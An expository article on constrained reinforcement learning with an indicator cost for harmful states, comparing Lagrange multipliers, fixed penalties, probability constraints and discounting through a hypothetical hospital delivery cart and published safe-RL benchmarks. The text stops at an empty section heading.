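# Using an Indicator of Harmful States as the Cost in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

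## Constrained reinforcement learning and the harmful-state cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, under a limit. Researchers use it mostly when the program controls something that can do damage, such as a robot or a chemical plant. The cost can be any number that a designer can compute at each moment. The simplest cost is 1 whenever the system is in a situation that someone has specified as harmful, and 0 otherwise.

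The vocabulary comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. An *agent* (the program) acts in discrete time steps. At each step it observes the *state*, a description of the situation full enough that the chances of what happens next depend only on the state and the chosen *action*, whatever came before. The action moves the world to a new state, often with some randomness, and yields a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given the current state. Adding up the rewards of a run gives the *return*,

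$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value; at $\gamma = 1$ delay makes no difference. Because the world and the policy can both be random, one policy produces different returns on different runs. What the agent maximises is the average over runs, the *expected return*.

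A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, keeps all of this and adds a cost, which accumulates over a run as reward does but in a separate account. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the *cost limit*. Reward ranks only the policies that meet the limit, and a policy over the limit is out however much reward it collects. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit. The standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Its publisher, Routledge, describes it as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as low delays and losses and high throughput. Harm has no special place in that framework and enters only through the designer's choice of cost.

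For the yes-or-no signal, let $H$, the *harmful set*, be the states that the designer counts as harmful. The *indicator cost* is

$$c(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In practice, the designer writes a test that a computer can run on any state, rather than listing the harmful states one by one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which drones provide a wireless network. One cost is 1 whenever the delay for urgent traffic exceeds 6 milliseconds, and another is 1 whenever a battery drops below 15%.

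In a hypothetical example, a delivery cart carries medicines and linen between hospital wards. The state includes the cart's position, speed and load, the positions of people nearby, and whether the cart is touching anyone. The cart decides once per second how to steer and change speed, and it earns a reward of 1 for each delivery. $H$ is the set of states in which the cart is touching a person. Without discounting, each second of contact adds 1 to the cost of a round, so pressing a nurse against a wall for five seconds adds 5, and a round without contact costs 0. If the designer sets $d = 2$ for an hour-long round, a policy is acceptable when the cart averages at most two seconds of contact per round.

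### The multiplier and the fixed penalty

Most learning algorithms can maximise only one number, so they need some device for respecting a limit on another. The usual one is a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda$, which acts as a price per unit of cost. The agent maximises $J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$ at the current price, and the algorithm then adjusts the price by a small multiple $\eta$ of the amount by which cost exceeds the limit:

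$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\bigr).$$

While the cart's average contact exceeds the limit, the Lagrange multiplier on contact rises and the policy shifts away from contact. Once contact is below the limit, the multiplier can fall again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone choosing between two actions when the multiplier is 4. Flying to a crowded spot at high power is expected to earn 5.2 more reward than the drone's average behaviour in that state, but also to incur 1.4 more cost, for a net value of 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4. Hovering is expected to earn only 2.8 more reward but to incur just 0.2 more cost, for a net value of 2.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.0, so it is the better choice.

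A designer could instead skip the constraint and write a fixed penalty into the reward, say minus $p$ for each second of contact. As Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position*, the arithmetic is the same as in the constrained method with the updating switched off. But the designer now chooses an exchange rate $p$ between deliveries and seconds of contact, rather than a limit $d$ on seconds of contact, and finds out how much contact results only after training.

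Ray, Achiam and Amodei write in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that there is no "invertible map" between the safety level a designer wants and the penalty that would produce it, at least none that the designer could check before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Finding the right value can take several training runs. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment from outside reinforcement learning, in which a neural network was limited to half of its parameters. They chose each new penalty by halving the remaining interval, and needed seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target.

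Sometimes no fixed penalty reliably produces the best policy within the limit. Suppose the cart has two routes. Through the busy ward corridor, it makes 10 deliveries a round and touches people for 6 seconds on average. By the service lift, it makes 7 deliveries and touches nobody. With a limit of 2 seconds on average contact per round, the best policy is to choose the corridor at random one-third of the time, which averages 8 deliveries and 2 seconds of contact. If the penalty is below half a delivery per second of contact, the corridor scores higher, and contact averages 6 seconds. If the penalty is above one half, the lift scores higher, and the cart averages one fewer delivery per round than the best policy. At exactly one half, the two routes and all mixtures of them tie, so training may end at any of them.

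The optimal multiplier in this example is one half. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why combining the reward and cost into a single reward, even with this multiplier fixed, may not solve the constrained problem. The best policies for a constrained problem may all be randomised, but a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that does not randomise.

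Adjusting the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the cost) throughout training gets around this, but imperfectly. Suppose the cart always switches at once to whichever route is better at the current multiplier. When the multiplier is below one half, the cart takes the corridor and exceeds the limit by 4 seconds, so the multiplier rises. When it is above one half, the cart takes the lift and stays 2 seconds under the limit, so the multiplier falls at half that speed. The cart therefore takes the corridor in about a third of the updates. The limit holds on average over training, but about a third of the policies break it. Real policies change more gradually, but the swings still occur. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes how oscillation and overshoot lead agents to violate their constraints during training. Its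 method damps the swings by making the multiplier also respond to the current size of the excess and to how fast the cost is changing.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, compares the two designs directly. Tomilin and colleagues trained several variants of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and called a final policy safe if its average cost per run stayed below 25. The variant that subtracts the cost from the reward was safe in 50% of the 24 cases, and the variant with a Lagrange multiplier in 96%. On the hardest level the figures were 25% and 100%. However, the multiplier variant had the highest reward among the safe methods in only 2 of the 24 cases. Some other fixed penalty might well have been safe more often, but the right penalty can't be worked out from the limit of 25 alone. The multiplier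 variant doesn't require working it out, and when the limit was changed to 15 and to 35, it adapted in all the tasks.

### From fatal states to Safety Gym

The harmful-state cost is older than these benchmarks. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, considered decision processes with "fatal states" and defined a policy's risk as the probability of entering one. Most work at the time used "risk" to mean something else, usually the variance of the return. Geibel sought the best policy whose risk stays below a user-chosen threshold, and formulated this as a CMDP with a discounted return and an undiscounted risk. Discounting only the return is sensible when the risk is harm, since a hospital may prefer earlier deliveries but has no obvious reason to care less about an injury because it happens at the end of the shift.

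Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, called harmful states "error states". They gave the example of a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The return is the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate for the same number to reflect the cost of an explosion, for instance when human lives are at stake. They also objected that a large negative reward will generally make an agent avoid error states, but the probability of reaching one remains unknown. Variance was also unsuitable as a measure of this risk. In their grid-world problem, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible.

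Geibel and Wysotzki use the indicator itself as the cost. An error state ends the run and incurs a cost of 1, so the total cost of a run is either 0 or 1 and its average equals the probability of an error. Their method for finding a policy is similar to the Lagrange multiplier method. It scores policies by a weighted return minus the risk, and raises the weight on the return until the risk exceeds the user's threshold. They tried it on a tank that feeds a distillation column, where the error states were those with the liquid level or the concentrations outside a permitted range.

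The cart's run continues after a contact, so unlike the chemical plant, the cart can visit the harmful set many times.

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) developed the method in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* with industrial plants in mind and tested it on a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives the turbine more power but also causes "humming" in the combustion chamber, which can damage the turbine. They call a step from one state to the next fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, which was −1 for the turbine. The reward function and the threshold therefore determine the harmful set. People don't label the states as safe or unsafe, although later authors, including Ray and colleagues, sometimes describe the work that way. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues then sorted the states by whether the agent could still be sure of avoiding a fatal step. Their aim was stricter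 than Geibel's, because the agent was never to take a fatal step, even while exploring.

By 2019, researchers were using many definitions of safety and had no common set of test problems. Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for agents that must stay safe while they learn. They argued that the task and what counts as unsafe should be specified separately, and that a constraint is the natural form for the second, but they did not argue for a particular algorithm. Part of their case was that, in engineering practice, making a system safe largely means keeping it away from hazards. They also noted that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and the cost limit expresses that point directly.

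Separate costs may also be easier to reuse. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for learning to assemble another, while a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. This advantage is a conjecture, and it holds only as far as the cost is right. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want.

Along with the proposal came Safety Gym, a collection of simulated environments. A robot (a simple point-like one, a wheeled car or a four-legged "Doggo") has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Scattered around are things to avoid:

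- circles on the floor that stand for dangerous areas
- fragile vases
- pillars
- buttons that are the wrong ones to press
- moving objects called gremlins

Each pairing of robot and task comes in three densities of such objects, which makes 27 environments, 18 of them with constraints. The layout changes at the start of each run so that the agent cannot memorise a path. By default, every cost in the constrained environments is an indicator, equal to 1 if the robot has done the unsafe thing and 0 if not. For their own experiments, Ray and colleagues merged the costs for different kinds of unsafe behaviour into one indicator. A robot that hits a vase while standing in a dangerous area therefore has a cost of 1 for that step, the same as for either alone.

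Later benchmarks kept the indicator but added other costs, and in 2026 it was still an ordinary choice among several. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, retained most of the objects and added tasks with a speed constraint, in which the cost is the robot's speed. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues use a binary cost when a robot breaks a speed limit, leaves the permitted area, puts a restricted foot on the floor or sweeps its arm through a hazard. For a humanoid under a low ceiling, the cost grows with the height above the threshold. For a robot walking along a path with danger zones, it grows with the depth of the foot inside the zone, so grazing the edge incurs a smaller cost than landing in the middle. CRAX offers the speed cost in both binary and graded forms, with binary as the default.

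### Three choices behind one cost

Safety Gym's software reports a cost at every step, but the algorithm determines how to turn those costs into a constraint, and the human designer sets the threshold. This division is also useful outside the benchmark, because an indicator cost combines three questions that have separate answers.

One question is which states belong in $H$. A state does not belong there just because the robot is near an object. The easier navigation environments in Safety Gym contain a vase that the robot may hit at no cost, because the designers did not list that contact as harmful. For the cart, $H$ currently includes contact with a person but not the moment just before, when the cart is moving too fast to stop.

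The designer must also choose how to add up visits to harmful states. A plain sum gives the same cost to one twenty-second contact as to twenty one-second brushes against a sleeve. The sum may be discounted or not, and the constraint need not be on its average. Ray and colleagues mention constraints on the probability of a large total, the average over the worst runs, or the expected cost in each state separately.

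The designer must still decide how much time in harmful states to allow. Safety Gym's environments come without a threshold, and CRAX uses a default of 25 for all its tasks, which is a convention for comparing algorithms. Neither helps a hospital decide how many seconds of contact per round its patients should tolerate.

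## What the accumulated cost measures

A hospital that limits contact needs to know what number it is limiting. With an indicator cost and no discounting, the total cost of one run is the number of steps that the run spends in $H$. Call this number $K$. For a run of $N$ steps, numbered from 0 to $N-1$,

$$K = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \mathbf{1}[s_t \in H] \qquad \text{and} \qquad J = \mathbb{E}[K] = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} P(s_t \in H),$$

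where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The last equality holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. The steps need not be independent. A cart that is touching someone now will probably still be touching them a second later, and the equation holds anyway.

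So the expected total cost $J$ depends only on how likely the cart is to be in contact at each step, taken separately. Grouping the same sum by state gives a second form. The *state occupancy* of a policy $\pi$ is the share of its time that it spends in each state,

$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t P(s_t = s), \qquad Z = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t,$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected total cost, discounted or not, is then

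$$J_c(\pi) = Z \sum_{s \in H} \rho_\pi(s).$$

Dividing the total by $Z$ gives a rate, the probability that a step drawn at random from the policy's runs is harmful. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) derives this form and recommends setting the limit as a rate. Without discounting, $Z = N$ and every step is equally likely to be drawn. The cart's hour-long round has 3,600 steps, so its limit of 2 seconds of contact is a rate of one step in 1,800. With discounting, the probability of drawing step $t$ is proportional to $\gamma^t$, so early steps are more likely to be drawn.

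Two policies with the same occupancy therefore have the same expected cost, whichever states the designer puts in $H$. Occupancy contains no information about the order in which a run visits states or which harmful steps belong to the same run.

### The chance of any contact at all

Suppose two carts each make runs of $N = 100$ steps. Cart A touches someone for exactly one step in every run. Cart B touches nobody in 99 runs out of 100, but in the other run it pins someone against a wall for all 100 steps. Both have an expected count of $J = 1$ harmful step per run. But the *probability of ever visiting* $H$, the chance that a run has at least one harmful step, is 1 for cart A and 0.01 for cart B. A hospital that counts incident reports would prefer cart B, while a patient might well prefer cart A because a brush in every run seems better than a small chance of being pinned.

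Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the chance of staying out of harm as the average of a product of indicators, which gives

$$P(\text{ever in } H) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{N-1} \mathbf{1}[s_t \notin H]\right].$$

The product is 1 only if every step is harmless. Its average depends on how harmful steps cluster within runs, so it can't be computed from the occupancy.

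The count still restricts the probability to a range. Let $V$ be 1 for a run with any contact and 0 for a run with none, so that the probability of ever visiting is $P = \mathbb{E}[V]$. A run without contact has $V = K = 0$. A run with contact has $V = 1$ and a count between 1 and $N$. Either way,

$$V \le K \le N V, \qquad \text{and averaging over runs gives} \qquad \frac{J}{N} \le P \le J.$$

Cart A is at the upper end of this range and cart B is at the lower end. $J$ equals $P$ times the average number of harmful steps in runs that have any, so converting between $J$ and $P$ requires knowing how long contact lasts once it happens.

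With hour-long rounds, a policy exactly at the limit of 2 seconds may touch someone in every round, or it may touch someone in only one round out of 1,800 but press against them for the whole hour.

Because of the upper bound, the designer can limit the probability of contact by limiting the expected count. If the expected count is at most 0.05, then at most 5% of rounds have any contact. But this limit also excludes some policies that have contact in fewer than 5% of rounds. For example, a cart that touches someone in 1% of rounds, for ten seconds each time, has an expected count of 0.1 and fails.

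### When the count is the probability

The upper bound becomes an equality if no run can have more than one harmful step. Geibel and Wysotzki's runs end at the first error state, so the expected cost equals the risk of an error. Their Proposition 4.1 proves this for every starting state, provided the costs are undiscounted.

The proof adds one artificial state that the agent moves to after any ending, good or bad. Moving from an error state to the artificial state costs 1, and every other move costs 0, so no run can incur the cost twice. The cost applies when the agent leaves the error state rather than when it enters, so the formula is also correct for a run that starts in an error state.

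An explosion at a chemical plant ends the run, but a tank's level drifting out of range does not, so Geibel and Wysotzki stopped their tank simulation artificially at the first violation. They required that, with a given probability, the level and concentrations stay in range for all 16 steps of a run. After one violation the run has already failed to do so, and further violations make no difference.

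A designer could likewise end each of the cart's simulated rounds at the first contact. A limit of 0.05 would then allow contact in at most 5% of rounds. But the brush and the crush would have the same cost, and the agent would get no practice at what to do after a contact, such as backing away. Ending the round also affects the total reward. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, error states carried no penalty in the reward, but they still lowered the return because a run that ended there could no longer earn the reward for reaching a goal. The cart would similarly lose the reward for deliveries it had not yet made.

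### Late harm at a discount

Proposition 4.1 also requires undiscounted costs, but many training algorithms discount them. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a one-step collision at step 500 adds $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$ to the total. A policy that is certain to have this collision, and no others, therefore satisfies a limit of 0.01.

For a cart that decides once per second, step 500 comes a little over eight minutes into the round. Longer contact can also pass if it comes later. A cart that pins someone from step 917 until the end of the hour has a discounted cost of just under 0.01, although the contact lasts about three-quarters of the round.

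A discounted count equals the expected undiscounted count in runs that have a 1% chance of stopping after every step. Hospital rounds don't end this way, so the discount gives too little weight to late collisions, which would be rare if rounds were cut short at random. In the rate form, about half of the weight falls on the first 69 steps.

Discounting breaks the guarantee that the probability of reaching a harmful state is at most the cost. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the discounted risk never exceeds the true risk and gives more weight to errors in the near future. They considered discounting the risk because their algorithm can oscillate when only the return is discounted. They suggested keeping two estimates, learning from the discounted risk and comparing the undiscounted risk with the user's threshold. In their grid world, this produced the same policy as learning from the undiscounted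 risk.

Roy and colleagues instead compare the limit with a plain average of the cost over all the steps in a batch of experience, so late steps count as much as early ones. They discount future costs only in the network that predicts them, for numerical stability.

### The length of a step

The accumulated cost also depends on how many steps the controller takes per second. If the cart presses a nurse against a wall for five seconds, that adds 5 to the accumulated cost at one step per second and 50 at ten. If the designer switches from one step per second to ten and leaves the limit at 2, the permitted contact falls from 2 seconds to 0.2. The designer can fix this by multiplying the cost of each step by its length in seconds, or by limiting the average cost per step instead of the total.

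The discount factor needs a separate correction when the number of steps per second changes. A factor of 0.99 per step is 0.99 per second at one step per second, but about 0.90 per second at ten steps per second. To keep the discounting per second the same, the designer would have to raise the per-step factor to about 0.999.

A fast agent can also pass through a harmful region between two steps. Suppose the hospital adds to $H$ a strip of floor half a metre wide, in front of a door that opens outwards. At 1.5 metres per second and one step per second, the cart moves 1.5 metres between steps. If the timing is random, only one crossing in three has a step that falls inside the strip. An agent that controls its own speed can learn to time its crossings so that no step falls inside the strip. The recorded count and the recorded probability of ever visiting $H$ are then both zero, even though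 the cart still crosses the strip.

Moving faster lowers the accumulated cost even when the region is too wide to jump in one step. Crossing six metres takes 12 steps at 0.5 metres per second and 4 steps at 1.5, so an agent that must cross has a reason to hurry, which may be the opposite of what the designer wants. Shorter time steps help with jumping but don't remove this incentive, because the cost measures time spent in the region. Testing whether the path since the previous step crossed the region also helps with jumping, but the cost then depends on a pair of states rather than on one.

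### Limiting the probability itself

If any contact with a harmful state counts as harm, the designer could directly constrain the probability of ever visiting one. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) argue for this in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a limit on the expected total cost allows every run to contain a violation as long as the amount stays within the limit, and that for a self-driving car a single collision is unacceptable. They call a policy $(1-\delta)$-safe if a run stays in the safe set throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$.

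They then compare two problems. One maximises the return subject to $P \le \delta$; call the best return $R_{\text{prob}}$. The other limits the rate of harmful steps to $\delta/N$, which is the same as limiting the expected count to $\delta$; call its best return $R_{\text{count}}$. Their result is

$$R_{\text{count}} \;\le\; R_{\text{prob}} \;\le\; R_{\text{count}} + \lambda\,\delta\,\frac{N-1}{N},$$

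where $\lambda$ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the count problem, expressed per unit of rate.

Both halves use the bounds for carts A and B. Every policy with an expected count of at most $\delta$ also has $P \le \delta$, so the probability limit allows every policy that the count limit allows. Every policy with $P \le \delta$ has a rate of at most $\delta$, so raising the rate limit from $\delta/N$ to $\delta$ allows every policy that the probability limit allows. Raising the limit this way can increase the best return by at most $\lambda$ times the change in the limit. The proof assumes that the agent's policies can represent any rule for choosing actions.

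The cart example from the previous section shows how much these numbers can differ. The corridor gives 10 deliveries and 6 seconds of contact on average, and the service lift gives 7 deliveries and no contact. Suppose that contact happens in 30% of corridor rounds and lasts 20 seconds each time, and let $\delta = 0.05$. Under the probability limit, the cart may take the corridor in one round out of six, which averages 7.5 deliveries per round. Under the count limit, it may take the corridor in only one round out of 120, which averages 7.025, about half a delivery fewer.

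The upper bound, however, is 97 deliveries, while the corridor alone gives 10. The multiplier is half a delivery per second of contact, or 1,800 deliveries per unit of rate, and the bound applies that exchange rate far beyond the point where the cart already uses the corridor every time. Chen and colleagues note that the gap is roughly $\lambda\delta$ for long runs and small when the constraint is easy to satisfy. When the run is long and the constraint greatly reduces the return, only the ordering of the two returns is useful.

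The probability is harder to train on than the count. Most algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient, an estimate of how a small change in the policy would change the quantity being optimized or constrained. The count is a sum, so an action can affect only the terms that come after it, whereas the probability comes from a product over the whole run. The 2022 paper by Chen and colleagues gave the first explicit formula for the probability's gradient, but when the agent estimates that gradient from a single run, a run with any harmful step contributes nothing. Their later version replaces the single safe-or-unsafe result for the whole run with an estimate, at each step, of the chance of staying safe from then on. Steps before the first harmful one can then contribute too, and the gradient estimate varies less.

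### A test on two robots

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid robot and a small drone, aiming to limit the probability of entering an unsafe state. Constraining that probability directly tended to stall learning, perhaps because the signal is so sparse, so they used a cost of $1 - \delta/N$ in unsafe states and $-\delta/N$ in safe ones, and required the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this again requires the expected count of unsafe states to be at most $\delta$. They also smoothed the cost so that it rises as a safe state gets closer to the edge of the safe set.

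They set $\delta$ to 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone. Episodes lasted 10 seconds, with 50 decisions per second for the humanoid and 100 for the drone. For walking, the safe set contained states in which the robot's base was at least 0.67 metres high, its tilt was within specified angles and its centre of pressure was within the area supported by its feet. Squatting required a base height of at least 0.4 metres, and crawling required the base and head to be no higher than 0.2 metres. The drone had to stay at least 0.1 metres away from obstacles and from the edge of its arena.

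Mestres and colleagues measured safety as the share of episodes with at least one violation, which estimates the probability of ever visiting a harmful state. Across five training runs per task, their method kept to the height limits in squatting and crawling, while ordinary PPO with the same reward did not. In walking, their method had substantially fewer violations than PPO and a similar final reward. In squatting, it was also safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, at about the same reward. PPO with a penalty in the reward did as well in squatting when the penalty was right, but there was no clear way to choose it beforehand. Without further training, the drone policy avoided approaching obstacles on the real machine.

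The theory covers much less than this. The training used a discount factor of 0.99, which halves the weight of a violation after about 1.4 seconds for the humanoid and 0.7 for the drone. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with discounting, the probability of a violation is at most $\delta$ times the average of $\gamma^{-t}$ over the run. For 500 steps that average is about 30, so the humanoid's bound is 3, and for the drone's 1,000 steps the bound is above 100. Since no probability exceeds 1, neither bound restricts anything. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that the experiments don't meet some of the assumptions.

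The robots probably did better than the bound partly because the implementation averages the discounted cost counted from every step of the collected experience, not only from the start of an episode. Late violations are therefore not discounted away.

### How long the contact lasts

Many brushes and one long contact can have the same expected count and the same probability. For example, ten one-second brushes in every run and one ten-second press in every run both give an expected count of 10 and a probability of 1, though they differ in how many harmful steps come in a row.

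Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). For each run, they divide the longest unbroken stretch of steps with a cost by the length of the run. They keep the largest value in each batch of runs that the algorithm collects between updates, and average these values over a period of training. In their experiments, they report EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the worst 10% of batches. They use EMCC to measure how an algorithm behaves while it learns, not as a constraint.

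Their illustration is an agent that must get as close as possible to the centre of a circle without entering a grey zone, where each step costs 1. Two paths have similar total costs, but the longest stretch in the zone is 8 steps on one and 3 on the other. On the hardest version of this task, the algorithms CPO and WCSAC both spent 11% of their training steps in the zone. Between the first and last thirds of training, EMCC fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for CPO and from 0.56 to 0.50 for WCSAC. CPO collected ten runs per batch and WCSAC only one. The largest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value, so the comparison was if anything unfair to CPO.

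CPO's violations during training were short, but its final policy had an average cost of 8.28 against a limit of 5, while WCSAC's had 0.01. Eckel and colleagues describe a clearer case, in which an algorithm had the lowest EMCC in the later stages because it had settled on a short path straight through the zone. Its final policy had a cost of 9. They recommend reading EMCC alongside the total cost. Each algorithm had only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

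### Seven kinds of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts constraints into seven types. One limits the expected total of an indicator cost, and is a special case of a second type, which allows an arbitrary cost. A third limits the probability of ever visiting a harmful state. A fourth limits the expected cost at each step separately. A fifth requires the total cost of a run to stay within a limit with probability 1. The last two require the same of the cost at every step, one with a fixed limit and the other with a changing limit.

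The table applies them to carts A and B without discounting, assuming that cart A's moment of contact is equally likely to be at any step.

| What the constraint limits | Cart A | Cart B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of ever visiting $H$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Expected cost at each step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total cost of every run (worst run) | 1 | 100 |
| Cost at every step of every run (worst step) | 1 | 1 |

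Only cart B meets a limit of 0.05 on the probability, and only cart A meets a limit of 1 on the total cost of every run. Neither cart meets a limit below 1 on the cost at every step of every run, because with an indicator cost such a limit forbids $H$ altogether.

Wachi and colleagues also prove how some of the types relate. They call the undiscounted expected count a conservative approximation of the probability, because every policy that keeps the expected count within a given limit also keeps the probability within that limit. They add that requiring a constraint to hold with probability 1 usually gives more safety and less reward, and that the choice of constraint should depend on how much safety the application needs.

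According to Wachi and colleagues, the algorithms in widely used open-source libraries mostly handle limits on the total cost, either on average or in every run. A hospital that wants at most 5% of rounds to have any contact would probably have to approximate that by limiting the average undiscounted number of contacts per round to 0.05, and accept fewer deliveries as a result.

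## The cost limit and what it lets an agent trade

A hospital that limits contact to an average of 0.05 per round still allows some contact, and the agent decides where and when it happens. According to *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), a limit far below 1 on an indicator cost keeps the agent away from harm, while a limit above 1 allows it several harmful steps. Any limit above zero lets the agent make trades, some of which a hospital might refuse if asked.

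For simplicity, suppose that a run is now a single trip by the cart, faster trips earn more reward, and each contact lasts exactly one step. The expected total cost is then the probability of contact on a trip.

### Mixing a safe route with a risky one

The cart can take a long route, which earns 5 and involves no contact, or a short route, which earns 10 and leads to contact on 20% of trips. The limit is $d = 0.1$. If the cart takes the short route with probability $p$, then

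$$J_c = 0.2\,p \le 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_r = 5 + 5p.$$

As with the corridor and the service lift, the best policy is a mixture. The largest permitted $p$ is one half, which earns 7.5 on average. A cart that had to take the same route every time would have to take the long one and earn 5. Each short trip has twice the contact that the limit allows, so the mixed policy meets the limit on average only because the long trips have no contact.

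The need to randomise comes from the shape of the set of policies. Let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The share of time spent in a state has to match the share that arrives there, so

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a'),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability that action $a'$ in state $s'$ leads to $s$. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains, every non-negative $x$ that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy. The equations are linear, so the possible values of $x$ form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never randomise. The expected return is also linear in $x$, and a linear function on such a solid always reaches its maximum at a corner. Ordinary reinforcement learning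 therefore never needs a coin toss. A cost limit slices through the solid and creates new corners along its old edges, and a point on an edge is a mixture of the two policies at its ends. For the cart, the ends are "always long" and "always short", and the cut falls halfway between them.

A single cost limit requires very little randomness. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that if any policy meets $M$ limits, some best policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. With one limit, the cart has to choose at random between two routes at only one junction. The paper also proves that some best policy stops randomising after a certain step.

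A hospital may still object to the coin toss. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges that randomised decisions are hard to defend when someone has to explain them or answer for them. Controlled pseudorandom numbers make a decision reproducible but no easier to justify. If randomness is forbidden, however, the cart loses 2.5 per trip, and in other problems the loss can be as large as the gap between the best policy and the worst. Forbidding randomness also makes the search harder. Checking whether any policy meets the limits is a linear problem, which computers solve quickly, when policies may randomise, but it is NP-hard when they may not, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof needs only an indicator, because two limits on visits to one location can force the agent to tour every other location exactly once before it returns, and deciding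 whether such a tour exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

If a run contained many trips, the cart could alternate between the routes instead of choosing by coin flip. The averages would be the same, but every second trip would still carry a 20% chance of contact.

Some researchers regard mixing as an advantage. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, give an example in which two routes earn 8 each but exceed the cost limit, while a third earns 3 and stays within it. A policy that takes the over-limit routes in one run out of five meets the limit on average and earns 4. A policy that must stay within the limit on every run earns 3, which they consider too conservative. That judgement is reasonable for one application they mention, an electric car that might run out of charge, but less obviously right for the cart,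 because the people it touches on short trips do not benefit from the long ones.

### One harm in place of another

Suppose the short route is closed and $H$ now also includes states in which the cart is scraping a wall. A narrow passage earns 8 and leads to a scrape on 10% of trips. A crowded passage earns 9, and the cart strikes a person on 10% of trips. Both passages have an expected cost of 0.1, so with $d = 0.1$ the cart always takes the crowded one. The total cost counts time spent in any part of $H$ equally, so the choice between two equally frequent harms depends only on reward. The merged indicator that Ray and colleagues used in their Safety Gym experiments has the same property.

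One fix is to give each harm its own indicator and its own limit, say 0.1 for scrapes and 0.001 for strikes. The cart may then take the crowded passage on one trip in a hundred and takes the narrow passage on the rest, for an average of 8.01.

The designer could instead keep the single limit of 0.1 and grade the costs, with 1 for a scrape and 100 for a strike. The cart then takes only the narrow passage, earns 8 and strikes nobody. However, both harms still count toward the same limit. If the hospital pads the walls so that scrapes no longer occur, the narrow passage incurs no cost, and the best policy is to take the crowded passage on one trip in a hundred. The padding thus leads to one strike per thousand trips, where there were none before. Separate limits prevent this, because reducing scrapes does not raise the number of strikes allowed.

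Both repairs require new numbers, either an acceptable frequency for each harm if the limits are separate or a ratio between harms if the costs are graded. Here the graded costs count one strike as much as a hundred scrapes, and someone at the hospital would have to justify that ratio.

### Reading the limit as a frequency

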